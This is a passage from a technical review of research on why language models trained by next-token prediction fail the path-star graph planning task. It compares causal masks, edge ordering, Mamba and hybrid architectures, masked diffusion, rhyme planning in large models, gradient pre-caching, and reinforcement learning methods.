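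The graphs had two to five paths of five nodes, or 9 to 21 nodes in total. Frydenlund ran each experiment eleven times and counted a run as successful if the network wrote at least 95 per cent of the test paths correctly. At first, the only successful runs were four by the encoder-only network on graphs with two paths. All the failed runs overfitted. To prevent this, Frydenlund added a second example of each training graph, with a different goal, so that the network could determine which path to write only from the goal. The table gives the percentage of successful runs with this addition.

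| Network | Answer tokens hidden in training | 2 paths | 3 paths | 4 paths | 5 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder–decoder | None | 9 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder–encoder | Some | 64 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only | Some | 100 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Encoder-only, more layers | Some | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Encoder-only, more layers | All | 100 | 100 | 91 | 64 |

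The encoder-only results do not isolate the effect of the mask, because hiding answer tokens also limits the Clever Hans cheat. The encoder–decoder is a fairer comparison because it had the same next-token loss as the decoder-only network and the same correct tokens in its input. It succeeded in only 4 of 44 runs, but with two extra examples per graph it learned graphs with three paths in 5 of 11 runs. The decoder-only network failed every time, and although it had fewer layers than the encoder–decoder, a larger version also failed.

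Overfitting does not explain the difference. In the decoder-only runs with three or more paths, one extra example per graph stopped the loss on new graphs from diverging, but the network's accuracy on the first node was still at chance.

However, an unmasked prompt is not enough by itself. Without the extra examples, the encoder–decoder failed in all 44 runs. The encoder–encoder also did much worse than the encoder-only network, although neither had a causal mask and both were trained the same way. Frydenlund suggests, but did not test, that the encoder-only network may use the answer positions as working space while it processes the graph, which the other designs prevent.

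A network that can fill in hidden tokens in any order could write the path backwards from the goal, with one lookup per node. Frydenlund's networks did not learn to do this. They were equally accurate when they produced the whole answer at once, so they must have found the first node from the prompt alone.

### Keeping the mask and ordering the edges

Changing the order of the edges can test the causal constraint without changing the network. In the 2024 experiments, the decoder-only network succeeded in every run when the edges of each path were listed together in order and the goal came before the graph. But in this layout the first node is always the same number of positions before the end of its path, so the network can find it just by counting back.

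In 2025, Frydenlund therefore interleaved the paths at random while keeping the edges of each path in order. For the paths 12 → 7 → 31 → 58 and 12 → 44 → 90 → 23, the prompt might list:

12→44, 12→7, 7→31, 44→90, 90→23, 31→58.

Counting back no longer works, because a varying number of edges from the other path can come in between. The next table gives the percentage of the five runs for each graph shape in which an eight-layer decoder-only network learned the task. With fully shuffled edges, all 40 runs had failed.

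| Nodes per path | 2 paths | 3 paths | 4 paths | 5 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 7 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 40 | 0 | – | – |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Some of the unsuccessful runs had made progress. With two paths of twelve nodes, four of the five runs beat chance by more than ten percentage points.

When the edges are in order, the network can solve the task with one rule. At each edge, it looks back for the edge that leads into the current one and copies the first node recorded there. At 7→31, it records that the path began with 7. At 31→58, it finds 7→31 earlier in the prompt and copies the 7. The last edge of the path then carries both the goal and the first node.

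In a shuffled prompt, the network usually also needs the separate rule for the opposite order, because the four edges of a five-node path can appear in 24 orders and only one runs from the start to the goal.

The shuffled task is still solvable with the mask, since the last position in the prompt can trace the path back from the goal. The networks did not learn this solution, but they did learn the task when the order allowed a simpler way to join the edges.

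Ordering the edges also makes the prompts less varied. Two paths of five nodes allow 40,320 edge orders, but only 70 if each path stays in sequence. A network might memorise these 70 orders on the smallest graphs. Memorisation is less likely to explain success on four paths of five nodes, which still allow about 63 million orders and which the network learned in every run.

The causal constraint is therefore part of the cause, at least for Transformers. Mamba probably has the same difficulty, because it also reads the edges from left to right and would need both rules to join them as it reads, but Frydenlund did not train Mamba on ordered edges. Frydenlund also found that ordering the edges and hiding some answer tokens worked better together than either did alone, which suggests that they remove different difficulties and that the causal constraint is only one of the obstacles.

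### Copying and looking up text

Transformers and Mamba share the causal constraint but differ in how they store earlier input. On some tasks, this leads to very different results when both are trained with the same next-token loss.

In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained networks with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. In a second experiment, all the networks trained on strings of up to 50 tokens until they copied them perfectly, and the researchers then tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the Transformers' accuracy declined more slowly. One Transformer, with a position encoding that the researchers designed for copying, remained almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

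A Transformer can copy a string by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the prompt, then writing the token that follows them. To test whether Transformers do this, Jelassi and colleagues planted repeated sequences in the strings, so that such a search would find two matches. Repeats of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy dropped with repeats of five or more. The network therefore seems to search for about five tokens at a time.

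Mamba cannot go back to the prompt, so it must have the string in its state before it starts copying. A state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ strings. To copy random strings of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$ symbols with at least 50 per cent accuracy, a network therefore needs

$$b \ge L \log_2 D - 1$$

Storing 300 letters takes about 1,400 bits. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers would hold 32,000 bits, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why Mamba learned so slowly. The architecture seems to have affected how easily the network learned to use its memory, as well as how much memory it had.

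The same difference appears in pretrained models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers pretrained on the same text. The models had to find one person's number in a phone book included in the prompt. When the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). Yet the Mamba models were slightly better than Transformers of the same size at predicting the next token of ordinary text.

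The order of the prompt matters for Mamba too. In another experiment, the networks had to find a short sequence in a string and write what came next. Mamba generalised perfectly to strings longer than those in training when the sequence came before the string in the prompt, because it could keep the sequence in its state and ignore everything that did not match. It did poorly on longer strings when the sequence came after. Bachmann and Nagarajan used the harder order for Mamba, with the goal after the graph, but Mamba's high cheat scores suggest that it retained the edges.

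Hybrid networks combine recurrent layers with attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the design of Olmo 3, a Transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent layer. They kept the training as similar to Olmo 3's as they could. The next table gives scores on RULER, a standard test of how well models handle long prompts. YaRN and DroPE are methods for adapting a model to longer prompts than it was first trained on.

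| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

This is consistent with the results on copying, because a quarter of the hybrid's layers could still attend to the whole prompt. The attention layers that the team replaced had covered only the latest 4,096 tokens, so the hybrid gave up little direct access to distant text. It also saved memory, since each recurrent layer stores about 1 megabyte during generation, compared with 16 megabytes for each attention layer it replaced.

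### Keeping track of changes

Recurrence should help when an answer depends on a long series of changes, such as the position of a ball after many swaps, but Mamba in its original form does not have this advantage. In 2024 experiments by Merrill and colleagues, both Mamba and Transformers needed more layers to handle longer lists of rearrangements, as the formal limits on fixed depth would suggest. The researchers also extended a simpler state-space model, which normally updates its state with the same matrix at every token, by letting that matrix depend on the current token. Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor, whereas such a matrix can mix the numbers. The extended model needed only one layer and could still process the tokens of a training text in parallel.

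Mamba is also limited because the factors that multiply its state lie between 0 and 1. To track parity, meaning whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a network could multiply a number in its state by −1 at every 1, so that the sign gives the answer. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 never changes the sign. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) cites a proof that Mamba cannot solve parity at every length with finite precision. According to the paper, recurrent networks of this type need factors that can be negative and that depend on the input. Even so, a network that can track parity will not necessarily solve the harder path-star task.

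Gated DeltaNet stores a matrix $S_t$ and updates it as follows:

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

The vector $k_t$ works like an address and $v_t$ is the new content. The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly it overwrites the content at the address. With $\beta_t = 1$, the new content replaces the old. If $\beta_t$ can reach 2, the layer can also swap two rows of its state. For $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$,

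$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix exchanges the rows. The second, with $\beta_t = 1$, replaces both rows with their average, so the difference between them is lost.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests this difference with networks of 275 million parameters. The networks were trained with an ordinary language-modelling objective on lists of 8 to 256 updates to variables, then tested on lists of up to 64,000 updates. In the easiest lists, a variable never changed after its first value was set. In the others, updates gave variables new values, added to their current values, or swapped two variables.

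Networks with only Gated DeltaNet layers solved the first three kinds of list perfectly at all lengths. They also learned swaps at the training lengths, but only the version with $\beta_t$ up to 2 kept working on longer lists, up to about ten times the training length. The version with $\beta_t$ up to 1 began to fail just beyond the training length. Hybrids with attention followed the same pattern as their recurrent layers. The Transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. On the other three kinds of list, they failed either just beyond the training length or at about ten times that length, depending on how they encoded positions.

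The paper proves that rounding can make a network with $\beta_t$ up to 1 repeat in a cycle, as it must to track additions that return to zero after reaching a maximum. This was unexpected because earlier theory, which assumed exact arithmetic, seemed to imply that such a network could not track these additions.

The training data already included lists of only eight updates, so a lack of easier examples does not explain the Transformers' failure. Sorting the swap examples from easy to hard made almost no difference to most of the networks. In the path-star task, by contrast, adding shorter paths let the same Transformer learn.

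Mozer and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in language. Suppose a story mentions a man with a fishing pole who drives to the bank. In a study of Gemma 2, a Transformer with 9 billion parameters, the meaning "river bank" emerged only in the deeper layers. The lower layers cannot use that interpretation when they process later words, so the model may answer a question about a cash machine as if the man had gone to a financial institution. Repeating the same layers adds depth but does not remove the limit, because each new state must still come from a later layer or repetition than the one before.

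The recurrent layers' advantage may not appear after ordinary pretraining. Without special training on the update lists, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid both reached only about 90 per cent accuracy when the updates gave variables new values. On lists with swaps, both did no better than random guessing among five possible answers.

### Masked diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models differ from ordinary language models in both attention and objective. During training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens, and a network without a causal mask predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the network starts with all tokens hidden and fills them in over several steps.

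*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates the change in objective from the change in architecture. The diffusion objective is mathematically equivalent to next-token prediction averaged over all possible token orders. A decoder-only Transformer can therefore train on it and keep its causal mask, as long as its input includes the position of the token it has to predict next.

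With the same small Transformer and the same text, any-order training progressed more slowly at first than left-to-right training. Training on one fixed random order was also much slower. By the chain rule, the lowest possible loss is the same for every order, so these differences reflect how hard each order is to learn. When a tenth of the examples used left-to-right order, the network became better at predicting tokens in random orders as well.

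Xue and colleagues then compared networks with and without a causal mask on the any-order task. The masked network predicted text less accurately, which they attribute to its sensitivity to the order in which it receives the tokens. For a text of ten tokens, an unmasked network has to learn 5,120 different predictions, while a masked network has to learn about 9.9 million, because the same visible tokens in a different order count as a different input. Averaging the masked network's predictions over several orders eliminated the difference in accuracy. The masked network also generated text about 25 times faster than an existing diffusion model without a mask.

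Both the objective and the attention therefore affect how well a model predicts text. Xue and colleagues tested models with at most 350 million parameters and did not measure planning. Frydenlund's experiments on the path-star task roughly separate the two factors, because the encoder-only network was trained much like a masked diffusion model. In the 2025 experiments, a decoder-only network with a causal mask usually learned five-node paths when Frydenlund hid some of the answer tokens. The encoder–decoder, which read the prompt without a mask but saw all the earlier answer tokens, succeeded occasionally. Hiding answer tokens and removing the mask from the prompt can therefore each help without the other, but the experiments used different training data and network sizes, so they do not show which helps more.

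Masked diffusion has also done well on other puzzles. *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diffusion model solved 91.5 per cent of Countdown problems, compared with 45.8 per cent for autoregressive models, and all the Sudoku puzzles, compared with 20.7 per cent. The diffusion method also gave more weight to difficult parts of the answer during training. The comparison therefore changed at least three things and cannot show which produced the gain.

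### The reversal curse

A language model that has learned "A is B" in training often cannot infer "B is A". Berglund and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), where they found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent. Models can reverse such a statement when it appears in the prompt, so the failure applies to facts stored in the weights.

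The training objective may explain why a network trained on "A is B" can fail to recall A when given B. Next-token training on that text teaches the network to predict B from A, but never A from B. Masked diffusion sometimes hides A and leaves B visible, so the network learns both directions. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) reports that the diffusion model LLaDA beat GPT-4o at recalling the line before a given line of a poem. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the two models also differ in their training data and many other respects.

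Golovneva and colleagues tested this more directly in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained ordinary left-to-right language models on text in both normal and reversed order, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. The models kept their causal mask and next-token loss, so neither prevents a network from learning both directions if the data contain them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks likewise needed examples of each edge in both directions to memorise large path-star graphs.

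## What large trained models show

The networks in the path-star experiments were small, and most were trained only on that task. Large language models train on varied text, and most then go through reinforcement learning. When researchers find planning in a finished model, they learn that the whole process can produce it, but usually not which part was responsible. To find out, they would need a second model that differed in only one respect, and developers rarely train one.

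### Rhymes chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet and writes towards it, rather than looking for a rhyme at the end. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Components of its internal vectors that represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" components, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the last word.

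As Maar and colleagues point out, this evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one closed model. Haiku was also trained further to be an assistant after pretraining, so the study can't show that next-token pretraining alone produced the ability.

Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions without instruction tuning. To steer a model toward a new rhyme, they averaged its internal vectors at the end of lines with that rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to a single token of a new prompt. Most models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme changed too. Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after the intervention it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

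They also removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the word it chose belonged to the original rhyme family more often than by chance, so the rest of the line must have led towards that rhyme.

The intervention is harder to interpret because in most of these models it worked best at the last word of the first line, where it may simply change which word the model has to rhyme with. That would show that the rhyme influences the whole next line, but not that the model has already chosen the word that will end it.

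In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguish information a model contains from information it uses. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the upcoming rhyme from a model's internal vectors. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. For Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion.

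Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, although the probes had found the rhyme at the line break. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. They may plan just as much, because a Transformer can attend to the rhyming word whenever it needs to and does not have to store the rhyme at the line break.

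*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word and also shape the words before it. One prompt asks for the word for someone who handles financial records. The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs the noun before it can choose the article.

Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals were examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed made it more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had a rudimentary form of the same mechanism.

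The article comes only one word before the noun. On couplets, where a plan has to reach further ahead, the larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that a planned word shaped the line leading up to it. Maar and colleagues, by contrast, say implicit planning is universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Much of the disagreement is probably because Maar and colleagues looked for an average shift towards a family of rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for a specific word.

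### How later tokens train earlier positions

It may seem odd that next-token training produces such plans at all, since the target at the line break is only the next word, "His". But later positions can read from the line break by attention, so the loss on "rabbit" also depends on what the network computed there. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by treating the weights at each position as a separate copy. If $\theta_i$ is the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

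$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction of the next token, while those with $j > i$ train a position to compute information that helps predict later tokens. Under teacher forcing, the network processes the whole correct text in one pass, so gradients from the loss on each later token can reach every earlier position.

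Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching when a position computes something useful only later. Under the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. To tell these apart, they trained networks "myopically", blocking the terms with $j > i$.

They first used an artificial task in which each position receives a random number $x$. The network usually has to output that number, but with probability $p$ it has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten preceding numbers. This sum is much easier to compute if each of those positions has already computed its own sine. The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A network that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

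| Positions that need the sum | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

In the first row, the chance that any later position will need a given sine is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10 per cent, but the network still learned to compute it under ordinary training.

Myopic training on natural language did little harm to a model the size of GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation over pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters.

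Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third route, which they call circuit sharing. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position also appears at others where it has no immediate use.

Rofin and colleagues used this account to explain the known weakness that Transformers trained on the board game Othello represent the board imperfectly. They found that these networks represent a square more accurately if it affects which moves are legal next. The loss on the next move directly trains only the representations of those squares, while representations of the other squares depend on pre-caching and circuit sharing.

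In very small models trained on children's stories, blocking the gradients from later tokens raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, and perplexity from about 13 to about 27. This effect is much larger than Wu and colleagues' result for GPT-2 would suggest. Probes recovered parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model, so grammar does not explain the difference. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracks how far the story has progressed.

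Rofin and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B, a large pretrained model that they could not retrain. They removed one feature at a time and measured the ratio between its effect on the next token and its effect on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio were often related to code or other formal structure. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The features that mattered most for later tokens contributed less to these predictions than other features. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

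A probe's ability to predict later tokens from a model's vectors is poor evidence that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future output, though the model plans nothing. In Ma and Rui's tests on ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than predictions from word frequencies alone. The rhyme results are more convincing because the researchers changed the supposed plan and the text changed with it.

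### Why this is compatible with the path-star failure

Gradients from later tokens also reach earlier positions in path-star training. The loss covers only the answer, so the network learns to process the graph in the prompt from these gradients alone. Even the Clever Hans cheat depends on them. An induction head can follow the edge 7→31 only if an earlier layer has marked the 31 with the preceding label, 7, and the network has no use for this mark until it writes the answer. In one of Rofin and colleagues' experiments, myopically trained networks could not learn a very similar two-layer operation.

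The path-star network therefore receives the right kind of gradient, but once it has learned the cheat, working out 31 before writing 7 would not lower the loss.

In the couplet, the correct earlier words do not determine the last one. "His hunger was like a starving" could continue with "wolf", "dog" or "rabbit". Suppose a model that ignores the rhyme gives "rabbit" a probability of 2 per cent, while one that uses it gives 40 per cent. The loss on that word falls from 3.9 to 0.9. The rhyme also helps the model predict earlier words, because the people who wrote the training couplets often chose those words to lead up to the ending. Even knowing the final sound but not the exact word helps the model, whereas a path-star network gains nothing from completing part of a chain of lookups.

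*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found lookahead in path-finding. The study measured how much information a network's computation on the prompt contained about later output tokens. The amount was comparatively high on a task with long paths, after both next-token and multi-token training. On text generated from a formal grammar, it declined steadily for tokens further ahead. Next-token training can therefore produce lookahead when a task requires it, though the path-star result shows that it does not always do so.

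### Reinforcement learning on path-star graphs

Reinforcement learning changes the objective while leaving the network as it is. The model generates a complete answer, a program scores it, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average reward

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,R(x,y)\,]$$

where $y$ is an answer that the model itself generated for prompt $x$. The correct earlier tokens no longer appear in the input unless the model writes them. If the Clever Hans cheat were the whole problem, one might expect this to solve it.

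Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, tested this on path-star graphs. They applied several reinforcement learning methods to models that had learned the usual guess from next-token training. Accuracy stayed at $1/d$ or below with REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the average reward, and with RPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *PITA* (2025) repeated the comparison and reported the same failure for REINFORCE, RPO and DPO, which also learns from pairs.

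The failure of REINFORCE follows from the form of the task. Each graph has only one correct path $r$. If that path earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward for a prompt is just the probability of $r$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(r \mid x) = P_\theta(r \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(r \mid x)$$

The second factor is the gradient that ordinary next-token training uses. With two paths, a network that guesses the first node and then follows edges succeeds half the time, so reinforcement learning gives it this gradient at half strength. The first node remains just as hard to learn. Some methods also penalise departures from the original model, but the penalty adds no information about which first node is correct.

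Zhou and colleagues' own method, Q♯, came close to perfect accuracy, as did an earlier method called controlled decoding. Neither changes the original model's weights. Each trains a second model to estimate how well an answer will turn out if it continues with a given token, and uses the estimates to adjust the original probabilities. For Q♯, the adjusted probability of token $y$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{R/\eta}\right]$$

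where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $R$ is the eventual reward and $\eta$ sets how closely the result must stay to the original. Suppose the original model gives 7 and 44 equal probability and the second model has learned that only 7 leads to the goal. With $\eta = 0.5$, the probability of 7 rises to 88 per cent. With $\eta = 0.1$, it exceeds 99.99 per cent.

The second model still has to find out where each path leads. It can learn to do this even though the first node is so hard to learn, probably because its training examples include later positions in each answer. After 12, 7, 31, 58, it only has to compare the last node with the goal. Judging 31 takes one lookup, and judging 7 takes two. Wrong paths, such as 12, 44, 90, 23, provide examples with zero reward. The method thus gives the model easier versions of the first decision, much like the mixed path lengths and random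 goals in Frydenlund's experiments.

### When rewards teach a model to write out steps

Reinforcement learning can improve a model more when the model can write intermediate steps. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers to find the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples included the running parity after each bit, and the rest contained only the answer. After next-token training on roughly ten million examples, the model's most probable answers were still short and no better than chance. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 per cent almost at once, while the answers grew from 1 token to 50.

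The model had already learned both kinds of answer. When the researchers sampled from it, it wrote the steps about a quarter of the time and was then correct. Otherwise it guessed. If $p$ is the share of long answers, the accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 62.5 per cent for $p = 0.25$. Always choosing the most probable token hid this ability. A long answer begins with the first bit, and half of the short answers happen to begin with the same symbol. Having written it, the model will continue only if $p$ is greater than $(1-p)/2$, which means that $p$ must exceed one third. Tsilivis and colleagues found a threshold of about one third in their experiments and proved it for a simplified model.

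The long answers are correct twice as often as the short ones, so they are rewarded more often. If each round trains the model only on its own correct answers, and the model reproduces their proportions exactly, the share of long answers rises from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$ in one round.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 25% | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Sampled answers correct | 62.5% | 70% | 79% | 86% | 92% |

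A single round raises the share above one third, so the most probable answer becomes a long one. The network has learned to use a method that next-token training had already taught it, not to compute parity in one step. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the recipe is efficient in their simplified model as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare, and they observed similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B on school and competition mathematics.

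*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task even closer to path-star graphs. The prompt lists the edges of two separate chains and names a starting node, and the model has to find the end of that node's chain. It may write other nodes first, but the reward depends only on which end it reaches. A one-layer Transformer can solve this by writing the chain node by node. It would earn the same reward by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it reached the end.

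They prove that training a simplified one-layer network on this reward leads it to follow the chain directly, and that the solution extends to longer chains, if enough training examples start near the end. In the chain 12 → 7 → 31 → 58, a prompt that starts at 31 needs one step and one that starts at 12 needs three. Without the easy examples, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after training for a time exponential in the chain's length. A model that starts far from the end reaches one end or the other almost by luck, so the reward carries little information about whether its first step was right. Easy examples of this kind also help next-token training on path-star graphs.

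Reinforcement learning may also help through exploration. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a small Transformer to find routes through one fixed graph of 100 nodes. For their theory, they assume that the model's prediction depends only on the current node and the target. Under that assumption, supervised training teaches the model how often each next node followed that combination in the examples, but nothing about combinations that never occurred. With rewards of 0 and 1, a policy gradient method amounts to supervised training on the correct routes that the model generates. These can include routes missing from the examples, and the team found that this exploration improved generalisation.

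A path-star prompt has only one correct answer, so there are no new routes to discover. In the fixed graph, the model's routes became less diverse during training despite exploration, and this continued after it reached perfect training accuracy. Q-learning, which estimates future reward for each step, avoided this loss of diversity when the team rewarded individual steps as well as outcomes.

### What a successful reasoning model can prove

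In an online *FAQ*, Nagarajan accepts that reinforcement learning or written reasoning could help a model overcome the path-star failure. Nagarajan then asks whether a better pretraining objective would save computation and data, whether reinforcement learning can teach skills the model lacks, and what happens when rewards are very sparse, as in creative work. Some tasks may also be hard to divide into written steps.

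The work on parity and chains supports the second and third concerns, since both recoveries depended on worked examples or easy problems. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the *FAQ* concedes too much about reinforcement learning by itself. In their experiment, a guessing network finds the correct path in one attempt out of $d$, so the reward was not sparse, yet REINFORCE still failed.

An existing language model may have acquired a skill in some way other than next-token training on demonstrations. Nagarajan made this point in reply to readers whose own language model solved the task, and it also applies to far more impressive achievements. In 2026, language models that had gone through pretraining and reinforcement learning proved open mathematical results. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly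 one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, 2026). In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators. An internal model found the argument and proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

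These proofs refute any general claim that systems built on language models cannot carry out long, original reasoning. They do not show what causes the path-star failure, because the companies have not published the models' architectures or full details of their training. The models' success may come from the pretraining data, reinforcement learning, long written reasoning, repeated attempts or some change to the network. A model that writes out its reasoning before the answer also avoids the particular difficulty of the path-star task.

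### Large recurrent and hybrid models

The comparison between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid is the closest larger-scale counterpart to the one between GPT-Mini and Mamba. Olmo Hybrid leads on long prompts, but the test mainly requires a model to find and use information in the prompt, so the lead does not show that the hybrid plans better. Part of the largest gap also comes from adapting the two models to long prompts with different methods. Because the hybrid still has attention layers, its results cannot show what a purely recurrent model would do.

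The couplet experiments suggest a more informative comparison, between transformers and a pure Mamba model. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B kept attending to the last word of the first line. Mamba has no attention, so it would have to carry the rhyme forward in its state. Replacing that state at the line break should therefore change the rhyme even if the model had not yet chosen a word. To tell a plan from a memory of the sound, researchers would have to look for changes in the middle of the second line.

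### Multi-token prediction in production

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* names DeepSeek-V3 as a leading model that uses multi-token prediction. DeepSeek-V3 makes its extra predictions in sequence, whereas the small path-star models used independent heads. The proof about backward search therefore does not directly apply to DeepSeek-V3.

A developer may use the method for two reasons. The additional targets may improve what the network learns, and the extra heads can then be discarded after training. The heads can also be kept to speed up generation by drafting tokens that the main model checks in a single pass. If one token is drafted per pass and the main model accepts it 80 per cent of the time, each pass produces 1.8 tokens on average. Drafting does not improve the text when the check preserves the main model's own choices.

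A successful model's use of multi-token prediction is therefore weak evidence that the objective improved its reasoning. Measuring the objective's effect would require a second model with the same architecture, data and computation but without the extra targets. Gloeckle and colleagues reported gains on mathematics and code from such training, though the comparison of models with about 1.3 billion parameters showed none in general language understanding.
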